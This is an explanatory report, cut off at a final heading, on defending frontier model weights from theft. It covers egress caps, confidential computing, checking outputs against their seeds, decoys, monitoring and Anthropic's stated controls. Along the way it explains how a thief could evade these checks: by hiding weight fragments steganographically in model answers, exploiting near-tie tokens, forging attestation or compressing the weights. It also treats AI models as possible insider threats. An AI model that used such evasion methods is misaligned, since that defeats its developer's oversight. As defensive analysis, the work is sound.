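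Requiring two people to export the weights can greatly reduce the chance of theft. Suppose 50 people can each export the weights alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding to steal them or losing control of their account. The yearly chance of a theft is then 4.9%. If an export needs any two of them, the chance is 0.12%. With only ten people on the list, the chance is 1.0% if each can export alone and 0.0045% if two are needed, so a developer should both shorten the list and require two people.

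These figures again assume independence, which can break down in many ways in an office. A colleague who approves forty requests a day may stop reading them. An administrator who can edit the approval rule, or reset both people's credentials, can bypass the rule alone. Changes to the rule and any emergency override therefore need two people as well.

A developer may give AI agents the same access as its staff. Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. On that view, an agent's approval shouldn't count as the second signature, particularly if another copy of the same model made the request.

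Two-person approval leaves the same gap as zero trust, because an intruder who takes over a machine already running the model doesn't need to request access to the weights.

### Separate networks and simpler machines

Segmentation makes that machine harder to reach. A developer can put the weights and the machines that run them in their own network, leave email, payroll and customer records outside it, and allow only specified kinds of traffic across the boundary. An intruder who gets in by tricking someone in the sales department then still has to cross that boundary to reach the weights.

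Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret US government programs would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much. She was talking about dividing information among staff, which stops people from sharing ideas. Isolating the machines that hold one set of files should interfere less with research, provided that the interface lets researchers do most of what they need.

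Realignment simplifies the systems inside the security perimeter. A machine that runs a model doesn't need a web browser, an email program or a working USB port, and it can block communication with any address that isn't on a short list. Ross and colleagues suggest such restrictions even though these reduce flexibility. Thiergart goes further and argues that SL5 requires radically reducing complexity, since each addition to a system gives attackers more to exploit.

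As part of Realignment, Ross and colleagues suggest offloading nonessential functions to outside providers that can perform them more securely. This removes work from the developer's machines, but the provider's software may stay connected to those machines, and an intruder could use that connection. Offloading payroll is reasonable if the payroll provider has no route to the weights. Sending the weights to an outside company for testing or compression is riskier because it creates a copy the developer doesn't control.

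Coordinated Protection includes finding such gaps between otherwise good safeguards. A developer might let only ten researchers access the weights but let the backup team read every disk. To catch this, someone has to trace each path to the weights from end to end. Ross and colleagues also recommend tests in which a friendly team plays the attacker, and they list these tests as a measure against automated exfiltration.

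### Temporary copies and connections

Ordinary work tends to produce many copies of a model's weights. Training software saves them at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of computing, and engineers make more copies to test, convert or compress the model. A version saved late in training may be nearly as good as the finished model. Non-Persistence means deleting each copy once it has served its purpose. Ross and colleagues also advise readers to "determine how temporary 'temporary' files are".

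Deleting a temporary copy may leave other versions behind, because a storage system may keep old versions or have already sent the file to a backup. If each temporary copy is encrypted with its own key, the developer can make every leftover version unreadable by destroying that key, as long as nobody has kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

The same technique applies to plaintext, the readable form of the weights. A machine can keep the weights encrypted on disk, decrypt them only into memory, and clear the memory when the job ends. This works well for an hour-long experiment but does much less for a machine that serves customers around the clock, because the plaintext may stay in memory for weeks.

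Connections can be temporary too. If a developer opens the link to another data center for two hours a month, the link is closed 99.7% of the time. But an intruder can wait for it to open, and two hours is enough to copy terabytes over a fast link. So the developer should also fix the destination in advance and have someone watch the transfer.

### Encryption at rest and in use

Ross and colleagues classify encryption as a form of obfuscation, one of four approaches within NIST's Deception technique. The other three are false information, decoys, and tainting, which plants hidden features in data to expose a stolen copy or the thief. A reader who takes the technique's name literally and dismisses deception as a gimmick could therefore rule out encryption, one of the best protections for weights. Ross and colleagues explain in a footnote that "Deception and Denial" would be a more accurate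 name, which makes the placement easier to understand.

Encryption at rest protects the stored file if the developer keeps the key in a separate system, ideally inside a tamper-resistant device that never reveals the key and decrypts only for approved requests. A thief who copies the disk then gets nothing usable. Encryption adds very little protection if the key is in a configuration file beside the weights.

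Encryption at rest ends when a machine loads the model. Protecting weights in use is the purpose of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shield a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including its administrators. Nvidia has offered it on data-center GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, since its H100 generation. RAND recommends it for weights. In outline, it works like this:

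1. The processor and the GPU set up a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. They encrypt the data that passes between them.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report of it with a secret key built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
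4. If both are in order, the key service sends the decryption key over an encrypted channel, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

An intruder who takes over the ordinary operating system then finds only encrypted data or memory they can't access. So does a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, which matters to any developer that rents hardware from one.

The arrangement still relies on the approved software. If the program that serves the model has a flaw, an attacker may be able to use it to send the weights out of the protected area. The flawed program would still pass attestation, which shows which program is running, not whether it is safe. The approved software should therefore be small enough to examine thoroughly, and changing the approved list should require two people, as an export should.

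The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. In attacks published since 2025, researchers with access to the inside of a server placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and used it to observe or alter encrypted data. In some cases they recovered the secret keys that chips use to sign their reports. With such a key, an attacker could forge a report and get the key service to release the weights to an unprotected machine. The GPU's protection can fail along with the processor's because it relies partly on protected software running on the processor.

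Chip makers generally don't promise that these features will hold against someone who can open the machine. Confidential computing is therefore much stronger against a remote intruder than against a technician in the data center, or a state that can recruit one. It also needs locked rooms, guards and staff vetting, which NIST's list of cyber resiliency controls largely leaves out. The key service can also refuse any machine that isn't on the developer's list of hardware in guarded buildings, so that a forged report from elsewhere isn't enough to get the key.

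### Techniques that can work either way

Diversity works well for keeping a service running. If half of a company's servers run different software from the other half, a single flaw can't disable them all. Its effect on secrecy depends on whether a thief must defeat both systems or can choose between them. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting through each of two different systems. If the weights sit behind both systems, the thief must beat both, and the chance of success is 0.25%. If each system holds its own copy of the weights, the thief needs to beat only one, and the chance is 9.75%. Ross and colleagues note that an attacker can look for the "path of least resistance" among the alternatives.

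A developer should use different products for successive barriers, but the same well-tested design wherever the weights are kept. It should also check that the products are in fact different, because two filters from different companies may share a software library. Ross and colleagues describe such diversity as more apparent than real.

Relocation, the best-known part of Dynamic Positioning, is meant to make an intruder's map of the network outdated. Ross and colleagues list it as a way to hinder data collection, and it may work for a small file that could be stored anywhere. A frontier model is harder to hide because it needs a large group of specialized chips, which only a few places have. Every move also requires a connection, temporarily creates a second copy, and may leave the first one behind. A developer gains more from moving its monitoring tools than from moving the weights.

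A related idea is to constantly transform the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could undo these transformations.

Ross and colleagues say that Unpredictability always accompanies another technique, and its value for secrecy comes from that technique. Asking staff to log in again at random intervals strengthens Privilege Restriction, and inspecting export records on random days makes it harder for an insider to time a theft. Moving the weights at random times does not remove the risk of moving them. An irregular schedule can also make it harder for defenders to tell a thief's transfer from a legitimate one.

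Substantiated Integrity is the easiest technique to mistake for protection against theft. A typical integrity check computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with one recorded earlier. If anyone has changed the file, the fingerprints almost certainly differ. But copying doesn't change a file, so the weights would pass the check during and after a theft.

The checks become useful when the developer applies them to the machines around the weights. Attestation, itself an integrity check, can show that a machine is running approved software before it receives a key. The developer can also check the integrity of the key service, the list of people who may approve an export, and the rules on the network boundary. An intruder who wants the weights may have to alter one of these first, and an integrity check can detect the change. Another form of the technique compares a system's behavior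 with its usual pattern. This form accounts for all eight of the technique's exfiltration entries, but it is monitoring in practice and helps only if someone responds in time.

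## Setting a limit on how fast weights can leave

The weights of a large model are much harder for a thief to move out of a company than a stolen password, which fits in one line of text. Brown and colleagues use the example of a model roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers) of 16 bits each. That comes to 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. An owner can use this size as a defense by setting an egress limit, an enforced cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time.

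The minimum time needed to steal the weights is then the file size divided by the cap. Sending 3.6 terabytes takes at least 80 hours with a cap of 100 megabits per second, and at least 333 days with a cap of 1 megabit per second. This minimum holds regardless of which flaw the intruder exploited, whose account they took over or how many machines they control, as long as everything they send crosses the capped boundary. Few other safeguards have this property, because most depend on a guess about the attacker's method.

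A cap only delays theft, though, and an intruder who stays for years could move 3.6 terabytes even at 1 megabit per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usefulness of a delay depends on the speed of the theft. If 10,000 servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before anyone can react. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it. One that takes years may yield a model that is no longer worth much, so a low enough cap makes weights a little more like a perishable secret, at least for a developer worried mainly about competitors.

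### Where the cap has to sit

The boundary should enclose every machine that can hold the weights in readable form, and as little else as possible. A cap on a whole company's outbound traffic has to allow for video calls, file sharing and backups, and a thief could use all of that capacity. If the boundary encloses only the machines that run the model, the cap just has to allow for the answers they send out, which need little bandwidth if they are text. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages, or 240,000 bits, a day. The total is 3 terabytes a day, an average of about 280 megabits per second, which a fast home connection can carry. A real cap would have to be somewhat higher to handle the busiest hours.

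An intruder who controls a server can change its settings, so the limit belongs in separate network equipment with separate administrators. It should apply to total outgoing traffic, since a thief can get around a limit on each connection by opening more connections. The developer also has to add up the limits across its sites. If ten data centers have the same limit, a thief inside all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

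Even a well-placed cap leaves several ways out:

- **Removable media.** A 4-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and holds the whole example model. Brown and colleagues assume a thief who can't reach the machines in person.
- **Insiders.** Someone with the authority to raise the cap, or to approve an export, doesn't have to beat it.
- **Uncapped links.** Developers need fast connections for backups, maintenance and the delivery of new models. Sending the example model to another data center in an hour takes 8 gigabits per second, nearly thirty times the average text traffic.
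- **Small secrets.** An encryption key of 256 bits passes through any usable cap in an instant. If a thief has already copied an encrypted backup from somewhere outside the boundary, the key is all that still has to leave.

If a developer sends encrypted weights over a fast link, the weights' secrecy depends on the key and no longer on the cap.

A cap also doesn't stop someone from training a new model to imitate the original's answers. This requires only ordinary customer traffic, and Brown and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it doesn't copy the weights.

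### How long a hidden theft would take

A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out customers' answers, and someone would soon notice. Brown and colleagues therefore model a theft that is harder to detect. The intruder has taken over a server and can read the weights, but the developer inspects everything that leaves and lets through only what looks like a normal answer. The intruder opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. Hiding data in innocent-looking content is called steganography.

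The number of days the theft takes is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

and the chance that it finishes without anyone detecting it is

(1 − p)^T

The symbols stand for the following:

- M is the size of the weights in bits, here 2.88 × 10^13.
- c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses the weights. It is 1 if they don't, and 1/32 in the most aggressive case that Brown and colleagues consider.
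- E is the amount of data the service sends to an average user in a day, in bits.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day. Brown and colleagues set the ceiling at 200,000, or 0.2% of all users, on the assumption that a larger number would be easy to spot.
- s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They use 0.1, based on research that managed to hide up to 5 bits in an English word of about 40.
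- p is the chance that the developer detects the theft on any given day. They use 0.001, or one in a thousand.

If a service sends only text, the thief can move 4.8 billion bits per day (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1). Stealing the full weights takes 6,000 days, more than sixteen years, and the thief has about a 0.25% chance of going undetected that long. At 1/32 of the size, the theft takes 187.5 days and has about an 83% chance of going undetected.

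Most of the 6,000-day delay comes from confining the thief to 0.2% of the accounts and a tenth of each answer. A thief who could use all the outgoing text traffic would need only 1.2 days for the full weights, and 54 minutes for the compressed ones. The confinement multiplies those times by 5,000, but it depends on the inspection of outgoing data and on the developer's ability to notice fake customers. If either fails, the theft may be over in hours or days. The 1.2 days is a guarantee of sorts because it follows from the cap alone, while the 6,000 days is an estimate.

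The developer can also change terms in the formula other than the cap. Stricter identity checks that cut the thief from 200,000 accounts to 2,000 would lengthen the theft of the compressed weights from 187.5 days to 51 years. Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1% to 1% would cut the 187.5-day theft's chance of success from 83% to 15%. The 0.1% figure is a guess, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational, and what a developer's monitoring can achieve is a separate question.

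The paper lists other limits. It assumes the chance of detection is the same every day, however much the thief sends, though a thief who sends more should be easier to catch. It tries ranges of values for some of the factors but doesn't estimate how likely each value is. It also leaves out the computing work of compression on the servers the thief has taken over, which the developer might notice. These omissions mostly make the thief's job look easier than it is. However, the formula doesn't apply to a thief who can turn off the inspection or who finds an uncapped link.

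### How small the weights can get

The compression factor affects the result more than any other property of the weights, and it is less certain than it looks. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they stop at about a quarter of the original size because the model has to run quickly in its compressed form. A thief can compress the weights further and do extensive repair after the file arrives. Brown and colleagues measured how much ability two small open models keep when that repair can include further training. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

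| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The result at 1.15 bits is the strongest, because the smaller model kept nearly all of its score at about a fourteenth of its original size. The repair used roughly 0.01% as much text as the model's original training. Brown and colleagues checked that the repair wasn't simply teaching the model afresh by giving the same training to random weights. Those weights scored 25.6, about the same as guessing, so the ability had survived in the compressed file.

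The factor of 1/32 corresponds to 0.5 bits per parameter, slightly below the lowest level in the table, where the small model had already lost 8 points. The larger model did much worse at comparable levels, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair. Brown and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B, a much bigger model, might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals and did not fully evaluate what the restored model could do.

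With the fourteenfold compression that kept the small model nearly intact, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time. This seems a better central estimate than 187.5 days and 83%, but it isn't a safe worst case for a developer to plan on. In one family of models that Brown and colleagues tested, the larger models compressed with less error, and frontier models are far larger than any of them. A thief may also accept a damaged copy of a very good model.

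The owner can do little to stop a thief from compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues tried training a model to resist compression, but this made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The owner should therefore plan the cap around the smallest file a thief would still want, which may be a tenth of the original size or less.

### Images, video and agents

A cap has to be loose enough for the service to work, and services are sending out more data. Brown and colleagues estimated the daily traffic of an average user under four patterns of use. Applying their formula to each, with the same 200,000 accounts and the same 10% share, gives these times:

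| What the average user receives in a day | Bits | Full weights | Weights at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| The text and one image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 242.64 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One picture a day increases the traffic 51-fold, which shortens the theft from 187.5 days to 3.7. To have an even chance of catching the slower theft, a developer needs to detect it with a probability of about 0.37% per day. For the faster one, the probability needs to be about 17% per day. With half an hour of video, the theft ends too quickly for a daily probability to be meaningful, and the cap is no longer a useful defense.

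Agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also increase the volume of output, even if they produce only text. A person can read only a limited amount each day, but an agent can write code and issue commands around the clock. If agents multiplied the text per user by 100, stealing the compressed weights would take just under two days. How much of that text has to cross the boundary depends on the system's design. A model's private reasoning can stay inside if no customer needs to see it, but every command to a tool on the customer's own computer has to go out.

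Larger models help a little, because the time needed to take the weights out grows in proportion to their size. But a model ten times as large would offset less than a fifth of the increase from that one daily picture.

For images and voice, a better remedy is to physically separate the machines that produce them from the language model's weights and limit the data that passes between the two, as Brown and colleagues suggest. The language model sends a short written description over a tightly limited connection, and a different system outside turns it into a picture. The image generator's own weights then sit behind a looser limit, which may be acceptable if they are less valuable. This doesn't work for a single model that generates the pictures itself. A developer that plans to build such a model is also deciding, probably without meaning to, how well it can protect the weights.

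### Checking that the answers are genuine

The share of each answer that can carry hidden data, s in the formula, is large because language models choose their words partly at random. A thief can encode a message by choosing among the many acceptable ways to phrase an answer. Rinberg and colleagues found a way to remove most of that choice.

The randomness in a language model isn't real randomness. For each token, the model computes a list of probabilities, and the software picks from the list using numbers derived from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer. A thief who changes the wording to hide data produces an answer that the seed doesn't account for. The checking works as follows:

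1. A gateway between the model's servers and the customers records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, isolated server picks some of these records at random and feeds them to a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest run with that seed would have been to produce it.
4. The security team looks into answers with too many unlikely tokens. It can slow down the accounts involved, isolate the server, or hold back answers until they pass.

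Two runs don't always match, even without tampering, because chips round their results and can add numbers in a different order each time. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were close enough to a tie for this to change which token was chosen. A careful thief could still hide information in those near-ties. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

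Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chat conversations. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, and the method cut the information a thief could hide in its answers to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise carry, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a thief who could have moved a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

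The paper gives the false-positive rate as less than 10^-2 (1%) in one place and as 10^-2 percent (0.01%) in another. In a million honest tokens, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false flags and a 0.01% rate would produce 100. A developer would need to find out which rate holds for its own traffic before deciding how many people to assign to the alarms.

The 200-fold slowdown is a calculated limit, and nobody tried to beat it in these experiments. The calculation assumes the best case for the thief, in which every token the checker would accept is fully usable for hiding data. But the prompts were ordinary ones, and the real slowdown may be smaller if a thief looks for prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues say this remains an open question.

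Multiplying the times in the formula by 200 would overstate the delay, because Brown and colleagues already assume that the thief can use only 10% of each answer. Replacing that 10% with 0.5% multiplies the times by 20. This estimate is rough because the two groups measure the traffic differently, but it would lengthen the text-only theft of weights compressed to 1/32 of their size from 187.5 days to 3,750, and cut its chance of success from 83% to about 2%. That would undo most of what the thief gained by compressing the weights.

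The method depends on the intruder not controlling the records, the seeds, the choice of which answers to check, or the checking server. It doesn't cover theft through side channels, such as the timing of messages. The checking server also needs its own complete copy of the weights, which is one more copy to steal. However, it needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so the limit on its outgoing data can be far tighter than the limit on the servers that face customers.

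### Sending fewer bits to customers

A developer can also lower the cap by compressing answers before they leave. Brown and colleagues trace this idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt. Identical small language models inside and outside the boundary both predict the next word of the answer. When the prediction is good, very few bits have to cross the boundary to confirm it. The machine outside then rebuilds the text and sends it to the customer over an ordinary connection.

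Common compression software such as gzip reduces text to about a third of its size. According to Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, earlier work with language models had reduced Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. They doubled the compression of model-written text by adapting a small model to particular subjects. When they also let the wording change, by first asking the large model for a shorter version of its answer, they reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. On a coding test and a math test, choosing the more compressible answers didn't make the answers worse.

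At 3%, the text traffic of 100 million users would average about 8 megabits per second instead of 280. A thief who took over the entire outgoing flow would then need 40 days to copy the full weights instead of 1.2. A copy 1/32 the size would take 30 hours instead of 54 minutes. This improves the part of the defense that doesn't depend on inspecting anything.

Compression is less effective against a thief who hides data in normal-looking answers. The amount of data a text can conceal depends on how unpredictable the text is, and compression that preserves the wording removes only the predictable part, so the thief can still hide as much data. Shortening the answers reduces that amount because there is less text left to choose, and checking the answers against their seeds reduces it further. Compression and checking therefore work best against different kinds of thieves, and a developer should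 use both if it can.

The ten bits in the title come from a more extreme experiment, in which Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and then asked Claude Opus, a larger one, ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten answers had to cross the boundary, and they were less than half a percent of the size of a full response. Among problems that Haiku had first got wrong and a stronger model had got right, Haiku solved 23 to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on the harder ones after receiving the answers.

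Most of that improvement probably came from Haiku thinking for longer rather than from Opus's ten bits. As a control, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues let Haiku answer its own questions, and on seven of the eight benchmarks it came within six percentage points of the version with Opus's help. On two of them it did better alone. Customers who pay for a large model would also notice if they got a small one with hints, so for now only ordinary forms of compression could lower a cap on a commercial service.

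### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave, around the environments that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the company's new security measures as established practice elsewhere, but this one as more unusual and experimental. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish taking the weights before being detected, even after badly compromising its systems in other ways. Setting a limit had also helped already by forcing its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why.

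Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists these controls first among ten notable protections for the company's weights. It claims only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The description doesn't give the rate, which is understandable because that figure would be useful to a thief. Without it, though, an outsider can't calculate the number of days in the formula.

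Both documents set aside the attackers that cyber resiliency is mainly about. Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state groups. In 2025 it explicitly placed advanced persistent threats out of scope, and in 2026 it said that defending against state attackers who use new methods, or against insiders with access to the machines that process weights, would take more investment than it had made. An egress limit should still slow such attackers down, since it doesn't depend on how they got in, but they are also the most likely to find a way around it or recruit someone who can.

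The company has since moved toward checking outputs as well as limiting them. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of both the checking method and the compression study. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype, running on its live service, to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which makes later tampering detectable. Through the signatures, it has so far found one extremely rare and harmless glitch. This suggests that the system can detect small irregularities, but it has not yet been tested against a thief who is trying to evade detection.

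Anthropic has also been considering the stricter step of isolating the machines that hold weights from other networks. In May 2026 it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, though these mostly lacked the matching physical security. It also planned to run some of its model-serving systems in isolated environments soon. Those systems will still have to send answers to customers, so they will need a cap on how fast data can leave through the remaining connection.

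## Detecting and stopping a theft before it is complete

An egress limit delays a thief, but the delay helps only if the defenders use it to notice the theft and stop it. Monitoring therefore protects the secrecy of weights on one condition:

time to detect + time to isolate < time to steal a usable copy

All three times start when the copying starts. The time to isolate includes confirming the alarm, getting permission to act and cutting the connection. The time to steal a usable copy depends on the egress limit and on how small a file the thief would accept.

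In the earlier example of a text-only service, a thief who took over all the outgoing traffic could send heavily compressed weights in 54 minutes. Suppose the monitoring raises an alarm after 20 minutes, an analyst takes 25 minutes to confirm it, and the executive on call takes another 15 to approve cutting the connection. The connection would be cut after an hour, six minutes after the theft was complete. If software instead cut the connection one minute after the alarm, the thief would have 39% of the file, which is probably useless.

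An alarm after the copy is complete comes too late to keep the stolen model secret, but it can still help investigators work out how the thief got in and which model they took, and it can protect the next model.

An intruder usually has to spend time in the network finding the weights and getting access to them before copying starts. If the defenders find the intruder during that time, they can try to stop the theft before any weights are copied.

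### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its detection. *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations around the world, reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who stay longer, often in network-edge devices, such as routers, that lack the usual monitoring.

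The organization found the first evidence itself in 52% of the investigations, and outsiders gave the first warning in the rest. An outside warning may well come too late to stop a theft of weights, since outsiders often learn of a theft from what the thief does with the copy.

Dwell time is some evidence of how long an intruder can search and prepare without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show when the data left. A spy who stays for 122 days might copy the weights on the second day or on the last. A developer has to use its egress limit to work out how long the copying would take.

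We can also use these figures to roughly check the 0.1% daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues assumed in their formula for theft time. If the chance is the same every day, a median of 122 days implies about 0.57%. At that rate, the hidden theft that takes 187.5 days would succeed 34% of the time instead of 83%. But Kutscher also reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. If 400 days were the median, the same theft would succeed 72% of the time.

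### Why a state may be more patient than the averages

These figures include only intrusions that someone discovered, so the most successful intruders are the most likely to be missing. A spy who is still inside a network undetected at the end of the year, or who left without anyone noticing, doesn't count toward the median.

The global median also includes ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. These gangs keep their dwell times short because they have to reveal themselves to get paid. For a developer worried about states, 122 days is therefore a better starting point than the global median of 14 days.

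Many organizations keep their logs for 90 days, and Kutscher warns that after a 400-day intrusion they can't see how it began. Investigators who date the entry from the oldest surviving evidence will then underestimate the dwell time. He recommends keeping logs for much longer and storing network device logs centrally. A developer should also keep its logs where someone who controls the serving machines can't delete them.

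A state that wants a particular model may have a reason to wait that most thieves lack. If the developer is due to finish a much better model in the autumn, an intruder who gets in during the spring might do almost nothing for six months. Defenders would have very little activity to notice until the copying began, and that might take only one night. The long median for espionage doesn't mean the copying itself is slow.

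### Monitoring machines with a narrow job

A machine that serves a model is easier to monitor than an office computer, whose user might install a program, visit a new website or send a large file on any working day. The serving machine does far less. It loads the same weights, runs the same few programs, receives requests from known gateways and sends back answers. The developer can list these activities and investigate everything else, such as a person logging in, a connection to an unlisted address, or a program reading the weights file when nothing is starting up.

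NIST's Analytic Monitoring technique should work unusually well on such machines, and it can also cover the content of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe two filters that take little compute. One looks for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers, and the other uses a second language model to measure how surprising the text is. Both will catch a careless thief, but a capable one can hide data in text that looks ordinary. Recomputing answers from their seeds is a stronger method. A cryptographic proof that each answer came from the right computation would be stronger still, but producing one for a model the size of LLaMA-2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

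Monitoring can miss a thief who stays within the expected behavior, usually by sending data slowly. It can also miss a theft from a machine it doesn't cover, such as a backup server or a router. If the intruder was already present when the developer recorded what normal behavior looks like, the monitoring will treat some of the theft as normal. Someone who controls a server can falsify its reports, so part of the monitoring has to run on separate equipment.

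False alarms take up a security team's time even when each server rarely sets one off. If a developer monitors 1,000 servers and each has a 0.1% chance per day of setting off a false alarm, the team will get about one false alarm a day. If a real theft happens once in ten years, the team will investigate about 3,650 false alarms for each real theft, and it may be hard to stay careful through all of them. Requiring two independent signals from the same server would reduce the false alarms to one in about 1,000 days. But the signals may not be independent, because a faulty software update could set off both. Requiring both also means that a thief who avoids one of them would set off no alarm.

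Rinberg and colleagues note that their check on answers also flags bugs, so engineers have a reason to look into alarms even when there is no theft. This could make the monitoring easier to fund, and it means that someone outside the security team would notice if the monitoring stopped working.

### Knowing what an alarm means

Suppose two terabytes of data start to leave a data center at three in the morning. This could be a theft or the delivery of a new model to another site. An analyst with a calendar of approved transfers can find out which in a minute. Otherwise, the analyst may have to wake several people to ask whether the transfer was approved.

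NIST calls this kind of knowledge Contextual Awareness. For weights, it means an up-to-date list of the machines that hold them, the accounts that can reach those machines, the transfers staff have approved, and the services that would stop if someone cut a connection.

Context, such as which machine raised an alert, helps defenders decide which alerts to look at first. Kutscher advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because criminals who break into a network now often pass their access to a second group almost at once. The median time to this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team at a large company can't respond immediately to every alert, but it can do so for alerts on the few machines that have a route to the weights.

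The main weakness of this knowledge is that it goes out of date, for example when a researcher makes a copy that nobody lists or an engineer forgets to close a temporary connection. It can also give false reassurance, because a thief who copies the weights during an approved transfer may appear to be part of it, and an insider may have a genuine approval. The analyst should therefore check the destination and amount of data against the approval, as well as the time. Errors in the list also cause false alarms, which mostly take up staff time but also expose the error.

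### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy credential is a username and password, or an access key, that no employee or program has any reason to use. The developer leaves it where an intruder might find it, and any attempt to log in with it sets off an alarm. The developer can also plant a decoy file, perhaps named after an unreleased model, and have the storage system alert the security team when anyone opens it.

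Decoys suit weights well because they can raise an alarm before the copying starts, and because almost nobody should touch a decoy. A large enough decoy can also use up the thief's time. Copying a 3.6-terabyte decoy at 100 megabits per second takes 80 hours, the same time as copying the real weights. The decoy would need to contain a real but inferior model, since a thief could quickly recognize random numbers.

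If a thief picks at random from nine convincing decoys and one real file, there is a 90% chance that they open a decoy first. But an intruder may not have to guess. Someone who has taken over a serving machine can see which file it loads, and an insider may know which files are decoys. An untouched decoy is therefore weak evidence that there is no intruder.

Backup software, security scanners and curious employees also open decoy files. AI agents searching the company's storage for useful files may do so more often. The developer can exempt the backup software and scanners from the alarm, but a thief who takes over one of those programs is then exempt too. It is better to keep the decoys out of the paths these programs search, where possible, and to investigate the remaining alarms quickly. There should be few enough to make this practical.

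### Isolating machines automatically

Adaptive Response is the technique used to stop a theft after an alarm. Its fastest form is automatic isolation, in which software cuts a machine's outside connections as soon as certain alarms go off. The connections stay down while people investigate.

Automation makes most sense when the action does little harm and is easy to reverse. If one of 1,000 servers is disconnected by mistake, the others can take over its work and customers may notice nothing. Disconnecting a whole data center by mistake would cause an outage. A developer could therefore let software isolate a single server after one alarm and a group of servers after two, and have a person decide on anything larger. If that person hasn't answered by a deadline, such as ten minutes, the software should cut the connection anyway, because the developer can reverse an outage but not a theft.

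Isolation fails if the thief has another way out or has already taken pieces from many servers, because cutting off one server then stops only part of the theft. Cleaning a machine and reconnecting it may not be enough either. Kutscher reports that malware on network devices often survives restarts and standard repairs. Deliberate false alarms are also a risk.

Some evidence suggests that fast automated defense works, but it comes from a company that develops such defenses. In Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time against a defender that changed network rules during the attack. That range is too wide to infer much about any particular network. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders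 can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defenses will struggle to keep pace. One plausible reason is that a defender's mistake can stop its own company's service, while an attacker who fails can try again.

### The AI Security Institute's test

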